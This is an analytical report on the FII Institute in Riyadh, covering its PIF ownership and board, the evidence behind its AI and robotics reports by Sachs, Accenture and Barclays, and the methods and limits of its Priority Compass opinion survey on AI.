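# The FII Institute's reports on AI and robotics, and its Priority Compass survey

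## The FII Institute and how it produces its reports

The Future Investment Initiative (FII) Institute is a non-profit foundation in Riyadh. Its main event is the Future Investment Initiative, a yearly conference of financiers, company heads and politicians. Journalists call it "Davos in the Desert", after the World Economic Forum's meeting in Switzerland. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, announced the conference in September 2017 and held the first one a month later, as part of the government's Vision 2030 programme of economic and social reform. The institute has published more than a hundred titles by its own count, many of them on artificial intelligence and robotics. Since 2022 it has also run the Priority Compass, a survey of public opinion in up to 32 countries.

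Consultancies, banks, university researchers and partner companies write most of the institute's AI reports. The institute publishes them under its own name, often around one of its summits. How much weight a report deserves depends a good deal on who wrote it and what they had to gain.

### Ownership and leadership

A non-profit foundation of the PIF runs the institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *FII Institute Names Princess Maha bint Mishari Al Saud as CEO* (2026). Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the PIF's governor since 2015 and chairman of the state oil company Aramco, chairs the board of trustees. The FII Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the PIF as "founding partner", Aramco and the Ministry of Investment as "vision partners", and about forty strategic partners, at least ten of which the PIF wholly or mostly owns. One of these is Humain, the PIF's AI company, so the institute publishes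 on AI investment while its parent is a large investor in AI.

The board has eight other trustees. Princess Reema bint Bandar Al Saud is the Saudi ambassador to the United States, Matteo Renzi is a former prime minister of Italy, and Noel Quinn is a former chief executive of HSBC. Mohamed Alabbar founded the Dubai property developer Emaar, and Peter Diamandis founded the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions. Tony Chan is a former president of the Saudi university KAUST, and Adah Almutairi is a pharmaceutical chemist at the University of California San Diego. Richard Attias runs his own advisory firm.

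The FII Institute's *Our Leadership* page calls this board "independent". Most of the trustees hold no listed post in the Saudi state, which gives the claim some support. But PIF's governor chairs both the board and its committee on nominations and pay, and two of the six members of the executive committee are PIF officers, one of them its chief financial officer. Another member, Dina Powell McCormick, is president of Meta, which develops AI models. It is hard to see how a board chaired by PIF's governor could be independent of PIF, whatever freedom its members have in other matters.

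In June 2026 the trustees appointed Princess Maha bint Mishari Al Saud chief executive. She was previously vice president for external relations and advancement at Alfaisal University in Riyadh, according to the FII Institute's press release *The Board of Trustees appoints HRH Dr. Maha bint Mishari bin Abdulaziz*. Attias, who had been acting chief executive until then, still chairs the executive committee.

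The institute has three arms. THINK does research and publishing, XCHANGE holds the conferences, and ACT invests in young companies. In a press kit, the FII Institute (2024) described THINK's task as helping others to "curate ideas and produce insights", which is similar to a commissioning editor's job. The institute's management team, as listed in June 2026, included a director for ACT but not for THINK.

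XCHANGE is by far the most visible of the three. The Riyadh conference in October 2025 drew 10,200 registered attendees, and the institute valued the deals announced there at more than $50 billion. ACT is small by comparison. It invested $6.3 million in seven companies in 2021 and 2022, including a maker of fruit-picking robots and a developer of software that analyzes X-rays.

All three arms work on the same four focus areas: AI and robotics, education, healthcare and sustainability. The institute applies the AI and robotics label loosely. Its *AI & Robotics at a glance* page lists a report on regenerative tourism, a white paper on green finance in Hong Kong and the institute's annual report for 2024, so counting the page's entries would overstate how much the institute has published on AI.

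### How a publication comes about

The institute discloses little about who first proposes a subject, but it publicly invites potential partners to "co-produce knowledge & thought leadership" on its *Pillars guiding us forward* page. Its *Our Partners* directory has a page for each existing partner, where the institute displays joint publications beside interviews from its online television channel. A partnership's declared aims can also include publishing. When the American asset manager Franklin Templeton signed up for three years, the FII Institute announced that the two would "elevate thought leadership in the field of investment". Franklin Templeton's experts have since appeared in reports on sustainable finance and on the future of industry.

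Payment is harder to trace. The annual report names "knowledge partners", including Accenture, Kearney, the McKinsey Health Institute and Columbia University, but gives no payment figures for individual publications. It doesn't show whether the institute paid a consultancy to write or the consultancy wrote for free in return for exposure. The only clear disclosure of money concerns the journal *Nature*.

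The formats are easier to describe. The institute picked out 25 publications as highlights of 2025. Three were impact reports, its term for a themed issue that gathers articles by partners and invited authors. Four belonged to a series on the future of work, region by region, and four more summed up summits that had just taken place. Another four carried the label "priority champion report", a format in which a partner can write with a consultancy about the partner's own line of business. The one on "smart living", for instance, came from Bain & Company and Roshn, a housebuilder that the PIF owns outright. The rest included joint reports with consultancies, an op-ed, an "academic partner insight", the Priority Compass and a coffee-table book called *What is Prosperity?*

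The institute times much of its publishing to its summits, which include the October conference in Riyadh and smaller meetings abroad under the name FII Priority. The FII Institute (2025) dated its impact report *Frontiers of Intelligence* 17 May 2025, the month in which it brought some 600 people to Tirana for its first European summit. It launched the European volume of its future-of-work series at that summit and published the Asian volume in November, shortly before a summit in Tokyo. It released the Priority Compass at the Riyadh conference. In June 2026, two new articles on Europe's economy went to the top of the FII Institute's *Featured Publications* within a few days, around a summit in Rome on 19 June. This timing suits a conference organiser because it gives delegates something new to read about their region. It probably also means that when a text is finished depends more on the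 date of the event than on the state of the research.

### Who writes

Academics, most of them from Columbia University in New York, wrote the most substantial part of the AI list. The institute formed a partnership with Columbia in 2024, with the stated goal of imagining how each profession will have changed by 2050. Jeffrey Sachs, the economist who directs Columbia's Center for Sustainable Development, has written an op-ed on AI and the world economy, a report on early American evidence about graduate jobs, and another on growth and employment in developing countries. Yanis Ben Amor of the same centre wrote on the ethics of AI in schools with Cristina Goday of the University of São Paulo. These authors sign their work and have academic reputations to protect, which is some safeguard, but a weaker one than review by other specialists before publication.

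The institute also works with consultancies. It produced the white paper *The Role of AI in Sustainability: Boon or Bane?* with Arthur D. Little, and *Rebalancing Intelligence*, on AI investment in poorer countries, with Accenture. Such firms often have access to clients and data that a university lacks, but they sell advice on adopting AI, so they have little commercial reason to conclude that a company should wait.

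The institute's financial partners write about their own industry. Two State Street executives wrote *A View from the Inside*, about using AI in institutional investment, and the firm followed it in 2025 with an op-ed on AI and private markets. By the institute's account, State Street services nearly a tenth of the world's assets. Many of their readers also work in finance, which accounts for 49% of the institute's members.

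The interest is clearest when a company head writes about the company's own industry. Fred Thiel is chief executive of MARA, a Nasdaq-listed company that grew out of bitcoin mining and now sells energy technology for computing. In an op-ed for the institute, *Energy Generation Is Only Part of the Story*, Thiel argues that AI's future depends less on generating more electricity than on how operators transmit it, manage it and build it into data centres. That may well be right; new power stations are of little use to a data centre that cannot get a grid connection. The argument also closely matches what MARA offers, which its entry in the annual report describes in terms of balancing the grid and cutting the energy that AI computing needs. MARA is also a strategic partner of the institute. An op-ed is an honest format for such an argument, because readers expect a point of view. But the institute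 blurred the line between Thiel's view and its own when its introduction presented his thesis as the "clear message" with which the FII Institute was "reshaping the conversation".

The institute publishes work by many outside authors, which requires careful editing, but the editing is not always careful. *Rebalancing Intelligence* is about where investors put their money, but the institute's annual report twice describes it as a study of AI in the schools of India, Greece, Brazil and Kenya. That is the subject of a different publication, *Reducing Inequalities in Education Through Artificial Intelligence*, which has its own entry in the catalogue. It is therefore safer to cite a report from its own text than from the institute's summary.

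### The *Nature* features

Some of the best writing on the institute's website is journalism that it paid for. In December 2022 *Nature* published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, a themed supplement known as an Outlook, with articles on machines that imitate animals, touch sensors and software that keeps learning over its lifetime. The editors thanked the FII Institute for its financial support and added that the journal "retains sole responsibility for all editorial content". Under those terms, the institute could help fund a supplement on a subject it chose but had no say over the articles.

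The institute presents the same material differently. Its page for the supplement, *Powering up* (2022), carries the line "Published by FII Institute". A later feature on how scientists try to measure machine intelligence, the institute's *A test of artificial intelligence* (2023), is labelled "Produced by FII Institute". The institute's *Knowledge Center* lists ten such articles as work "in partnership with" Springer Nature, the journal's publisher. A visitor could easily conclude that the institute had reported and edited the articles.

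The articles show little sign of sponsor influence. One is about patients whose brain implants lost support when the makers abandoned the devices, a subject that a sponsor hoping to promote technology investment would be unlikely to choose. Another reports researchers' doubts about whether companion robots for old people are ready for wide use. This second article is weaker evidence of editorial independence, however, because the institute calls it a "Nature sponsor feature". *Nature*'s assurance of editorial control was for the Outlook and may not cover an article with that label.

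### From robots to jobs, 2022 to 2026

The institute's early reports were about machines and gadgets, such as robots that learn to walk, digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects) and 5G networks. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the subject became generative AI, and then its effects on investment, schools and employment. The table shows the main steps, and its latest entries come from the institute's *Featured Publications* as of mid-June 2026.

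| Date | Title | Author or partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Robotics Revolution* (impact report) | FII Institute |
| December 2022 | *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (Outlook) | *Nature*, with the institute's money |
| 2024 | *AI and the Future* (impact report) | FII Institute |
| 2024 | *AI for ESG* (impact report) | HSBC and Franklin Templeton |
| May 2025 | *Frontiers of Intelligence* (impact report) | FII Institute |
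| Autumn 2025 | *Rebalancing Intelligence* | Accenture |
| By early 2026 | *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs* | Jeffrey Sachs, Columbia |
| By early 2026 | *Energy Generation Is Only Part of the Story* (op-ed) | Fred Thiel, MARA |
| By early 2026 | *AI and Ethics of Smart Education* | Yanis Ben Amor and Cristina Goday |
| By June 2026 | *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* | Jeffrey Sachs, Columbia |
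| By June 2026 | *Artificial Intelligence for Climate Risk Prediction and Adaptation* | Thomas Chandler and Joshua DeVincenzo, with Columbia Climate School |

The institute's tenth Riyadh conference was scheduled for 26 to 29 October 2026, but a week beforehand the organisers postponed it until 2027. Azhari, Maccioni and colleagues (2026), in *Saudi Arabia postpones its 'Davos in the Desert' conference after attacks*, reported for Reuters on 19 October that the decision followed weeks of deadly strikes on the kingdom by Yemen's Houthi movement. The targets included Aramco's headquarters and Riyadh's international airport, where at least 18 people died.

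The institute gave participants another reason for the postponement, saying it wanted the anniversary edition to have the "full scale, quality, and impact" they expected, according to Arab News' *FII Institute postpones 10th annual conference to 2027* (2026). It also assured them that registrations and partnerships remained valid. On 12 November it set new dates of 25 to 28 October 2027. Princess Maha said the move was meant to secure high international participation, according to Xinhua's *FII Institute reschedules 10th Future Investment Initiative to Oct. 2027* (2026).

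The institute published its annual report in April and new AI titles by June, even though war with Iran was already disrupting conferences elsewhere in the Gulf. It is unclear whether the institute has kept up that pace since October, because the newest AI titles in the table predate the postponement of its October gathering. It still has the partnerships that supply most of its authors, but it has lost the gathering where it launched the Priority Compass the year before.

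## What the AI and robotics reports claim, and on what evidence

Most of the numbers in the institute's AI reports come from research that someone else did for another purpose. Sachs reviews studies by other economists, Accenture reuses an estimate from one of its own earlier reports, and an analyst at Barclays summarises the bank's forecast for humanoid robots. The qualifications attached to the figures tend to be left out when they are repeated, often in the institute's own summaries.

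### Graduate jobs in the United States

In the FII Institute's *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026), Sachs argues that technology has stopped favouring educated workers and begun to favour the owners of capital. From the late 1970s to about 2010, economists mostly described technical change as "skill-biased". Computers made graduates more productive and replaced clerks and manual workers, so graduates' pay rose relative to theirs. Sachs thinks generative AI is causing "capital-biased" change, in which a growing share of income goes to shareholders and less goes to workers at every level of education.

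The report is a literature review. Sachs has no dataset and makes no estimates of his own, so his thesis depends on how well the results he cites fit it.

The evidence is strongest on productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a customer-support centre with more than 5,000 agents as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 14–15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced resolved over 30% more. In a randomised trial by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals with access to ChatGPT finished writing tasks about 40% faster, and outside judges rated their work about 18% higher. As Sachs acknowledges, neither study provides much evidence about pay.

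For harm to workers, Sachs relies heavily on evidence from freelancers. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers whose services AI can replace to those in less exposed occupations. After the new tools came out, writers' monthly contracts fell by about 2% relative to the comparison group, and their earnings by about 5%. Freelancers who worked with images lost 3.7% of their jobs and 9.4% of their income. Freelancers have no salary or notice period to cushion them, so these losses are a poor guide to what happens to employees. The best evidence on employees comes from Denmark, where Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked survey answers about chatbot use to official records for some 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They found essentially no short-run effect on employment, earnings or hours.

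The case that AI is shifting income towards capital is weaker still, because the trends cited for it began before the technology. Labour's share of American national income fell by about five percentage points between the mid-1970s and the 2010s. Young graduates' chances of finding a job have declined since about 2000, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Sachs also points to the soaring value of seven large technology companies, but share prices reflect investors' expectations. This evidence is as consistent with the old trend continuing unchanged as with AI speeding it up.

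Sachs acknowledges that he found no general collapse in graduates' employment or wages, and that graduates still earn about 80% more than people who stopped at high school. He makes no detailed policy proposals for the United States, though he observes that strong unions and central wage bargaining once helped turn productivity gains into higher pay.

Sachs does not cite a Stanford Digital Economy Lab study that would have helped his case. TIME (2025) reported in August 2025 that the study had found a significant fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including software engineering and customer service. This bears more directly on his question than any evidence about freelancers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026 and saw some evidence that AI was reducing demand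 for young white-collar workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, however, describes the evidence as inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups as premature. Sachs's narrower claim, that entry-level office work is under pressure, is therefore a reasonable reading of disputed evidence, but his broader claim is a forecast.

The publicity for Sachs's report was less careful. The institute's web page for it describes AI as "quietly but rapidly rewriting the rules of work" for graduates. The day before publication, the PR firm Prosek Partners offered the report to a journalist under the heading "AI Impact on Entry Level Wages". The report contains almost nothing about entry-level wages except a mention of press stories about frozen starting salaries.

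### Jobs in developing countries

Sachs opens the sequel, the FII Institute's *AI-Led Growth and Jobs in the Emerging and Developing Economies* (2026), by restating his findings about the United States with more certainty. In January he wrote that AI would probably move income from labour to capital, and in March he describes this as already happening. He is optimistic about poorer countries, though.

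Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and coastal China all grew rich by using cheap labour to make goods for export, then moving on to harder products. Sachs expects AI and robotics to close that route, because cheap labour matters less once machines do the assembly. Most places would lose few existing jobs, because manufacturing employs 7.4% of workers in sub-Saharan Africa and 10.8% in South America, although the share in Vietnam is 22%. Farms, mines and plants that process raw materials would produce more and earn the foreign currency with fewer workers. Governments would tax those earnings and spend the money on schools, clinics and cities, where most of the new jobs would be.

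Independent work supports the contrast between rich and poor countries. According to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk of automation in developing countries, against 14.2% in high-income ones. The gap is much smaller for jobs that AI could make meaningfully more productive, which make up 16.2% of jobs in developing countries and 18.7% in high-income ones. However, the Bank for International Settlements' *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (2026) finds that advanced economies are generally better placed to gain in the near term, because gains depend on skills, institutions and digital infrastructure.

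Sachs's plan centres on education, which he proposes to fund in two ways. The first is a bond of thirty years or more, backed by multilateral development banks. The second is a "Diaspora Education Contribution", a payroll surtax on doctors, nurses, teachers and engineers who trained at public expense and now work in rich countries. The host country would collect it, up to the estimated cost of the person's training.

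In a model cited in the sequel, heavy borrowing for education raises growth in a representative low-income African country to about 8% a year for forty years, against 4.7% without it. The economy grows to about 22 times its original size instead of six times. Public debt climbs to around 120% of GDP in the 2040s before falling to zero by 2063. Sachs took the result from a volume that the African Development Bank published in 2024. Because it compares growth with and without the education spending, it doesn't estimate what AI would add. The borrowing also leaves the country exposed for decades if growth disappoints or lenders become unwilling to keep lending.

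Sachs calls the essay a sketch that needs proper modelling, and says readers should not take it for "a set of calibrated predictions". The title of the FII Institute's press release, *AI Is Rewriting the Growth Model for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2026), presents the change as already happening.

Sachs cites the Africa volume of the institute's own Global Future of Work series for his claim that services have unmet demand and are hard to automate. The FII Institute's *AI & Robotics* page describes five regional volumes with different methods. The first is based on a survey in nine Middle Eastern and North African countries about their readiness for new technology. The Americas volume covers 21 countries, with primary research in eight of them, and the Africa volume analyses 42 economies. Results from different regions may therefore not be directly comparable.

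### Investment in the Global South

In the FII Institute's *Rebalancing Intelligence* (2025), Accenture argues for more AI investment in poorer countries. It counted more than 23,000 AI start-ups founded in the Global South since 2010. Only eight had become "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion, compared with 305 in the North.

The funding figures cover three years and come from two commercial databases, CB Insights and Magnitt. Start-ups in the North raised $108.3 billion in about 1,263 deals, and those in the South raised $12.1 billion in 1,609. Southern companies closed more deals, but theirs averaged about $7.5 million, against $86 million in the North. Accenture left China out of both groups and counted only "AI-native" companies, meaning those that could not function without AI or that focus on developing AI products. The northern total of 1,263 deals is low for North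 America, western Europe and the rich countries of Asia together, which suggests that the AI-native definition excluded many companies.

According to the subtitle, the next wave of investment is "set to flow South". Accenture bases this on a survey it ran in August and September 2025 of 250 senior executives at private equity firms, venture capital firms and the venture arms of large companies, all working in 13 countries of the Global North. The sample is sensible for a question about northern money, but it leaves out southern investors, who know the markets best. Of those surveyed, 87% planned to increase their AI investments in the South within 12 to 24 months. This percentage doesn't show how much money will move, because an investor who planned to go from 1% of a portfolio to 2% counts the same as one who planned to go from 1% to 30%.

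Accenture's data on actual commitments, however, show a fall. The South attracted 28% of announced foreign direct investment related to AI over two years, but less than 20% as of June 2025. Foreign direct investment is money that a company puts into a business or facility abroad, such as a data centre. A few large projects can swing the total, but the falling share still weakens the case for a coming rise.

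It is also uncertain how badly the South is doing. Accenture puts the South's share of world GDP at 17%, but elsewhere argues that the South should receive 28% of all foreign direct investment "based on its share of global GDP" and gets only 24%. If the South's share of GDP is 17%, then its share of investment is higher than its share of GDP. The 17% and 28% figures may use different totals, since 28% would make sense if Accenture had divided by the GDP of only the countries in its study.

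The report also has smaller inconsistencies. One chapter gives the share of investors likely to join shared funding schemes, such as public-private funds, as two-thirds, then as 76% three pages later. The executive summary puts 95% of southern start-ups in "application and data layers", while a later chapter puts more than 95% in applications alone and calls data neglected.

In the text of *Rebalancing Intelligence*, the $10.3 trillion is the extra value that "responsible, people-centric" adoption of generative AI could create by 2038. It is unrelated to investment in the Global South. A note cites an Accenture report of January 2024, *Work, workforce, workers*, in which Shook and Daugherty simulated GDP in 22 countries under three scenarios. In the best one, companies adopt AI "in ways that place people and innovation at the center", and GDP in 2038 is $17.9 trillion above the baseline.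 The other two scenarios add $13.5 trillion and $7.6 trillion. The $10.3 trillion is almost certainly the difference between the highest and lowest of these figures.

It therefore measures the benefit of adopting AI well instead of badly, mostly in rich countries. Elsewhere in their report, Shook and Daugherty list 22 countries, presumably the same ones. Thirteen belong to Accenture's Global North, and another is China, which *Rebalancing Intelligence* excludes from the South. Shook and Daugherty published the estimate about twenty months before Accenture surveyed the investors. On its web page for *Rebalancing Intelligence*, the FII Institute claims that "this shift", meaning the planned increase in southern investment, "could unlock $10.3 trillion", but nothing in either report supports that claim.

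Accenture's recommendations are more modest than the headline. It advises investors to develop local talent, find local partners, invest in data centres and computing as well as applications, favour countries with a government AI strategy, and expect to wait more than seven years to sell a stake in some regions. Much of this advice is sound but general. The advice on government strategies suits the institute's founder, the PIF, because Accenture names it among the state bodies that give investors confidence.

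### Humanoid robots

The institute's report on humanoid robots, published in February (FII Institute, 2026), is a two-page op-ed by Zornitsa Todorova, who leads a research team at Barclays. Todorova expects the market to grow from $2–3 billion today to $40 billion by 2035, or to $200 billion in her "upside" scenario. The institute's web page for the op-ed, *The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* (FII Institute, 2026), mentions only the higher figure. Barclays had similarly announced in January that humanoids were "on track" for $200 billion.

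To grow from $2.5 billion to the lower forecast of $40 billion in ten years, the market would have to expand by about 32% a year. Reaching the higher forecast of $200 billion would take growth of about 55% a year. According to Barclays' *Robots roll out, economies rewire*, the higher figure depends on humanoids spreading from warehouses to services and private homes, where layouts vary. Todorova's examples all come from industry and logistics, such as the robots that load sheet metal at BMW's plant in South Carolina. In Bain's *Humanoid Robots at Work*, forecasts for 2035 run from $38 billion to more than $200 billion, so Todorova's two scenarios cover nearly all of that range.

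Todorova puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000, down from roughly $3 million a decade ago. Barclays also projects up to 24 million humanoids in China's workforce by 2035. At $100,000 each, they would cost $2.4 trillion, twelve times the market in the upside scenario, so the two projections are consistent only if prices keep falling steeply.

Todorova writes that because robots run almost continuously, a humanoid half as efficient as a person can deliver 25% more output a day, and one as efficient as a person can deliver 150% more. She doesn't state the robot's hours. If efficiency means output per hour, both figures imply that it works 2.5 times as long as a person each day (0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 and 1 × 2.5 = 2.5). For a person working an eight-hour shift, that means the robot works twenty hours.

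On that assumption, a robot needs only 40% of human efficiency to match one worker's daily output. But this compares a robot with a single person. A factory that already runs three shifts would gain little output from robots that match its staff hour for hour, so any gain would come mainly from lower costs. The calculation also leaves out the price of the robot, repairs and the people who supervise it. Todorova gives no measurement of how efficient today's humanoids are, so a robot that achieves the 150% figure may not exist yet.

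She recommends that investors look at the makers of motors, bearings and gears, which account for about half of a humanoid's cost, and at Europe, whose car industry knows how to build such parts. This advice depends less on the market reaching $200 billion, because suppliers could also do well in the smaller market if they can get the rare earths needed for the motors' magnets.

When the FII Institute introduced its impact report *Robotics Revolution* in 2022, it spoke of a "golden age for innovation in robotics", though it conceded that mid-twentieth-century visions of a 2020s full of intelligent robots had not come true quite as imagined. By 2026 the emphasis had moved from invention to market size.

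Even Barclays' lower forecast implies much faster growth than that of ordinary industrial robots. *Frontiers of Intelligence* (2025), the impact report on the FII Institute's "AI Inclusive" initiative, reproduces industry figures showing that the number of industrial robots in operation rose from 1.3 million in 2013 to 4.3 million in 2023. That is about 12% a year, over a decade in which AI also advanced greatly. The comparison is imperfect because the forecast is in dollars, while the industrial figures count units, and a new product can grow faster than an established one.

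### Access, ethics and safety

*AI and Ethics of Smart Education*, by Ben Amor and Goday, compares classrooms in France (representing the European Union), Qatar, Brazil, China, Japan and the United States. It covers generative AI and learning analytics, software that uses data on pupils' work to track their progress. The FII Institute presents the central question as whether AI can transform education without compromising children's "rights, safety, and futures". Comparing six such different systems is a good way to learn what rules are possible, but judging which rules protect children best would also take evidence about what happened to the pupils.

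*Frontiers of Intelligence* is about who gets to use AI. Its lead article warns that AI could become "a new layer of decision-making power", and that people in countries that don't build it would have to live with other people's decisions. The FII Institute calls for international standards on ethics, data use and accountability, which poorer countries would help write. It also wants communities to control the data they produce. These are principles more than rules, since the article doesn't specify what a developer would have to do, who would check, or what would happen if the developer refused.

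The institute launched its practical effort, the AI Inclusive initiative, in Riyadh in October 2024. One branch seeks private investments of $100,000 each for 50 pilot projects in emerging markets. Another offers training, and a third aims to widen access to the specialised chips that AI needs. The pilots would cost a total of $5 million, less than the average deal for a single southern start-up in Accenture's data. That could pay for useful experiments, but it would not noticeably narrow a funding gap of $96 billion.

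The main dangers in both the lead article and the description of the initiative are bias, exclusion and the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies. The report touches on misuse in its opening statistics, which show public dissatisfaction with cybersecurity and misinformation, but neither article discusses criminals or governments using AI to do harm, or whether people could lose control of advanced systems. Sachs's two reports and Todorova's op-ed do not discuss these questions either, which is less surprising given their subjects.

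The omission matters more in the FII Institute's training plans, which especially emphasize "explainable AI (XAI) and super AI (ASI)". ASI usually stands for artificial superintelligence, a system more capable than people at nearly everything. The institute promises to help emerging markets "responsibly navigate" such technology, but doesn't explain what responsible use would involve or how anyone would test such a system before relying on it.

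## How the Priority Compass measures opinion on AI

Unlike most of the institute's AI publications, the Priority Compass provides new data. Pollsters ask ordinary people about AI alongside the cost of living, health, energy and immigration. The results are a useful record of what tens of thousands of internet users thought in a given summer, but they are much less useful for tracking change because the institute has altered the questions, answer options and list of countries between editions.

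### The editions so far

The FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2023* (2023) covers 23 countries but gives figures from the survey's first year, 2022, for only 13 of them. Even the earliest "global" trend therefore compares two different groups of countries. Accenture and the forecasting firm Oxford Economics worked on the 2023 survey, and Ipsos, a French polling company, took over in 2024.

| Edition | Survey partner | Fieldwork | Respondents | Countries |
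|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Accenture and Oxford Economics | 3 July to 25 August | 50,655 | 23 |
| 2024 | Ipsos | 15 June to 27 July | 50,700 | 24 |
| 2025 | Ipsos | 1 August to 5 September | 61,316 | 32 |

The fourth edition came out on 28 October 2025, according to the FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025 Full Report* (2025). It was still the latest in June 2026. A fifth would probably have appeared at the Riyadh conference in October 2026, but the institute postponed the conference.

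### Who answers the questions

All three of these surveys were online and used quota samples. For the FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2025* (2025), Ipsos interviewed adults until its sample had fixed shares of each gender, age group, occupation and region, and of urban and rural residents. Quotas stop a sample from having too many young men from the capital, for example, but they can't correct for differences they don't cover. Someone who answers online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than a neighbour of the same age and occupation, which matters a good deal for questions about AI.

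In 2023 the institute gave a margin of error of about 2.19 percentage points for a typical national sample of 2,000. That figure is correct for a random sample, in which everyone in the country has a known chance of selection. A quota sample doesn't meet that condition, so the true uncertainty is unknown and probably larger.

The institute acknowledges that in 13 of the 32 countries surveyed in 2025, internet access is too limited for the samples to be nationally representative. These samples lean towards people who are "more urban, more educated, and/or more affluent". All 13 countries are among the 19 in the Global South group, so about two-thirds of that group's average comes from these samples.

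The real number may be higher. The FII Institute's *FII PRIORITY Compass 2024* (2024) put the same warning on 11 countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Ivory Coast and Nigeria. Ipsos surveyed those four again in 2025, but the new list omits them without explanation. An online sample seems unlikely to represent Nigeria but not Ghana. If the four were added back, Argentina and Türkiye would be the only countries in the South without a warning.

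The 2023 data suggest that a southern sample with too many well-off graduates could account for a good part of the South's apparent enthusiasm for AI. The institute compared an "advantaged" group, meaning college-educated city dwellers who described themselves as upper class, with everyone else. In the advantaged group, 62% found generative AI tools valuable in daily life, compared with 44% of the rest, a gap of 18 points. The gap between South and North on the same question was 21 points (57% against 36%). The comparison is rough because the advantaged group was spread across all the countries, so the two gaps overlap.

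The survey's "global average" is the average of the national results, with no adjustment for population, so New Zealand counts as much as India. The 13 northern countries make up 41% of the average, far more than their share of the population. Weighting by population would probably make the world look keener on AI, because people in the South are keener. But it would also give more weight to the samples from China and India, which both carry the warning.

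The institute calls the survey "a good approximation of public opinion at the global level", on the grounds that the 32 countries surveyed hold 66% of the world's population. But that figure includes many people who had little chance of taking part. The institute also says it surveyed none of the least developed countries, but it did survey Senegal, which is on the United Nations' list of them.

### What people thought of AI in 2025

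The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement in 2025.

| Statement (shortened) | All | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| There should be global rules for AI | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| AI should not make final decisions in areas like hiring, justice or healthcare | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Big technology companies will put profit before safety in AI | 80% | 81% | 78% |
| My country should develop its own AI | 77% | 73% | 79% |
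| AI in education will widen the digital divide | 76% | 73% | 79% |
| AI disinformation or deepfakes could topple governments | 66% | 69% | 64% |
| AI or automation will not replace my job | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| AI has had a positive impact on my everyday life | 61% | 47% | 71% |
| AI tools are a threat to society | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| I would trust AI to advise me on my savings | 50% | 33% | 60% |
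| Generative AI will create more quality jobs than it destroys | 49% | 35% | 58% |
| I would trust AI to diagnose me | 41% | 34% | 47% |

People in the North and South differ mainly in their experience of AI and what they expect from it, and largely agree about rules, companies and danger. People in the South are much more likely to have found AI helpful, but about as likely to call it a threat. This suggests that good experiences with AI don't do much to calm people's worries about it. The result is more striking because the samples are skewed towards educated city dwellers with good internet access, and one would expect them to be less worried.

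Opinion varied widely between countries. In China, Nigeria and Kenya, 86% reported a positive effect on their daily lives, compared with 31% in France. The figure was also higher among people under 35 (70%) than among those over 65 (42%). Trust in AI for medical diagnosis ranged from 27% in France to 73% in China, and was higher among men (47%) than women (36%).

People were also more hopeful about themselves than about others. Nearly two-thirds felt sure that AI or automation would not take their own job, yet about half doubted that generative AI would create more good jobs than it destroyed. Both beliefs could be correct, but the same pattern appears in the rest of the survey, where 76% thought their own life was going in the right direction and only 37% thought the world was.

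The very high figures need more caution. For every statement in the table, the only published answers are "agree" and "disagree", which add up to 100%. People tend to agree with a statement when a pollster reads it to them, especially if agreeing has no consequences for them. Other results from 2025 fit this tendency: 88% of respondents agreed that companies should try harder to buy locally, 85% that billionaires should give more back, and 82% that governments should introduce a guaranteed basic income. The 87% in favour of global AI rules is not unusually high for this survey.

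Agreement was lower when a statement mentioned higher prices. National self-sufficiency had 65% support "even if it makes products more expensive", and tariffs to protect jobs had 55% support with a similar condition. The statement about national AI, which 77% agreed with, mentioned no cost. This suggests that most people like the idea, but the survey didn't ask what they would pay for it. Attias, then acting chief executive, drew a stronger conclusion, taking the result as evidence of "a global demand for technological sovereignty".

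Support for "a global framework" does not show which rules people want. Someone who wants to ban AI weapons and someone who only wants labels on artificial images could both support one. In the 2024 survey, 57% of people in the South were satisfied with their own country's regulation of AI tools, against 29% in the North. A year later the two groups were almost equally in favour of global rules. Northerners may want them because they think their own governments have done too little, while many southerners may want to extend regulation they already approve of.

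The institute also asked about regulation in 2023, when 62% agreed that government should do more to regulate technology, including AI. Its agree-or-disagree questions that year offered a neutral answer. Because both the statement and the answer choices had changed, the rise from 62% to 87% does not establish a surge in demand for regulation.

### How much people care

People can hold an opinion about AI without thinking it very important. In 2025 respondents chose their country's top three priorities from a list of 13. Cost of living came first with 50%, followed by unemployment and poverty with 36% each. Technology got 8%, level with terrorism and ahead only of discrimination. Random choices would have given each item about 23%.

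Some of the 92% who didn't choose technology may still care about AI. The list had no separate entry for AI, and a respondent who feared losing a job to a machine might well have chosen unemployment. Those who did choose technology weren't necessarily worried about it. When the FII Institute asked people in 2024 why they had picked it, AI was the most common theme, but the answers ranged from an American's fear for creative jobs to an Indian's remark that better technology improves human life. Even so, the low figure helps put the 87% in context, since most people would like rules for AI but few would put technology ahead of rents, wages and crime.

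The earlier editions show how much such a figure depends on the question:

- In 2023 respondents chose three of six broad areas of concern, and 34% included technology.
- In 2024 they named the one area of six that concerned them most, and 4% named technology.
- In 2025 they chose three of 13 priorities, and 8% included technology.

Technology came last in 2023 and 2024 and second to last in 2025, so its rank barely moved. Putting these figures on one chart would make it look as if concern about technology had fallen sharply and then doubled.

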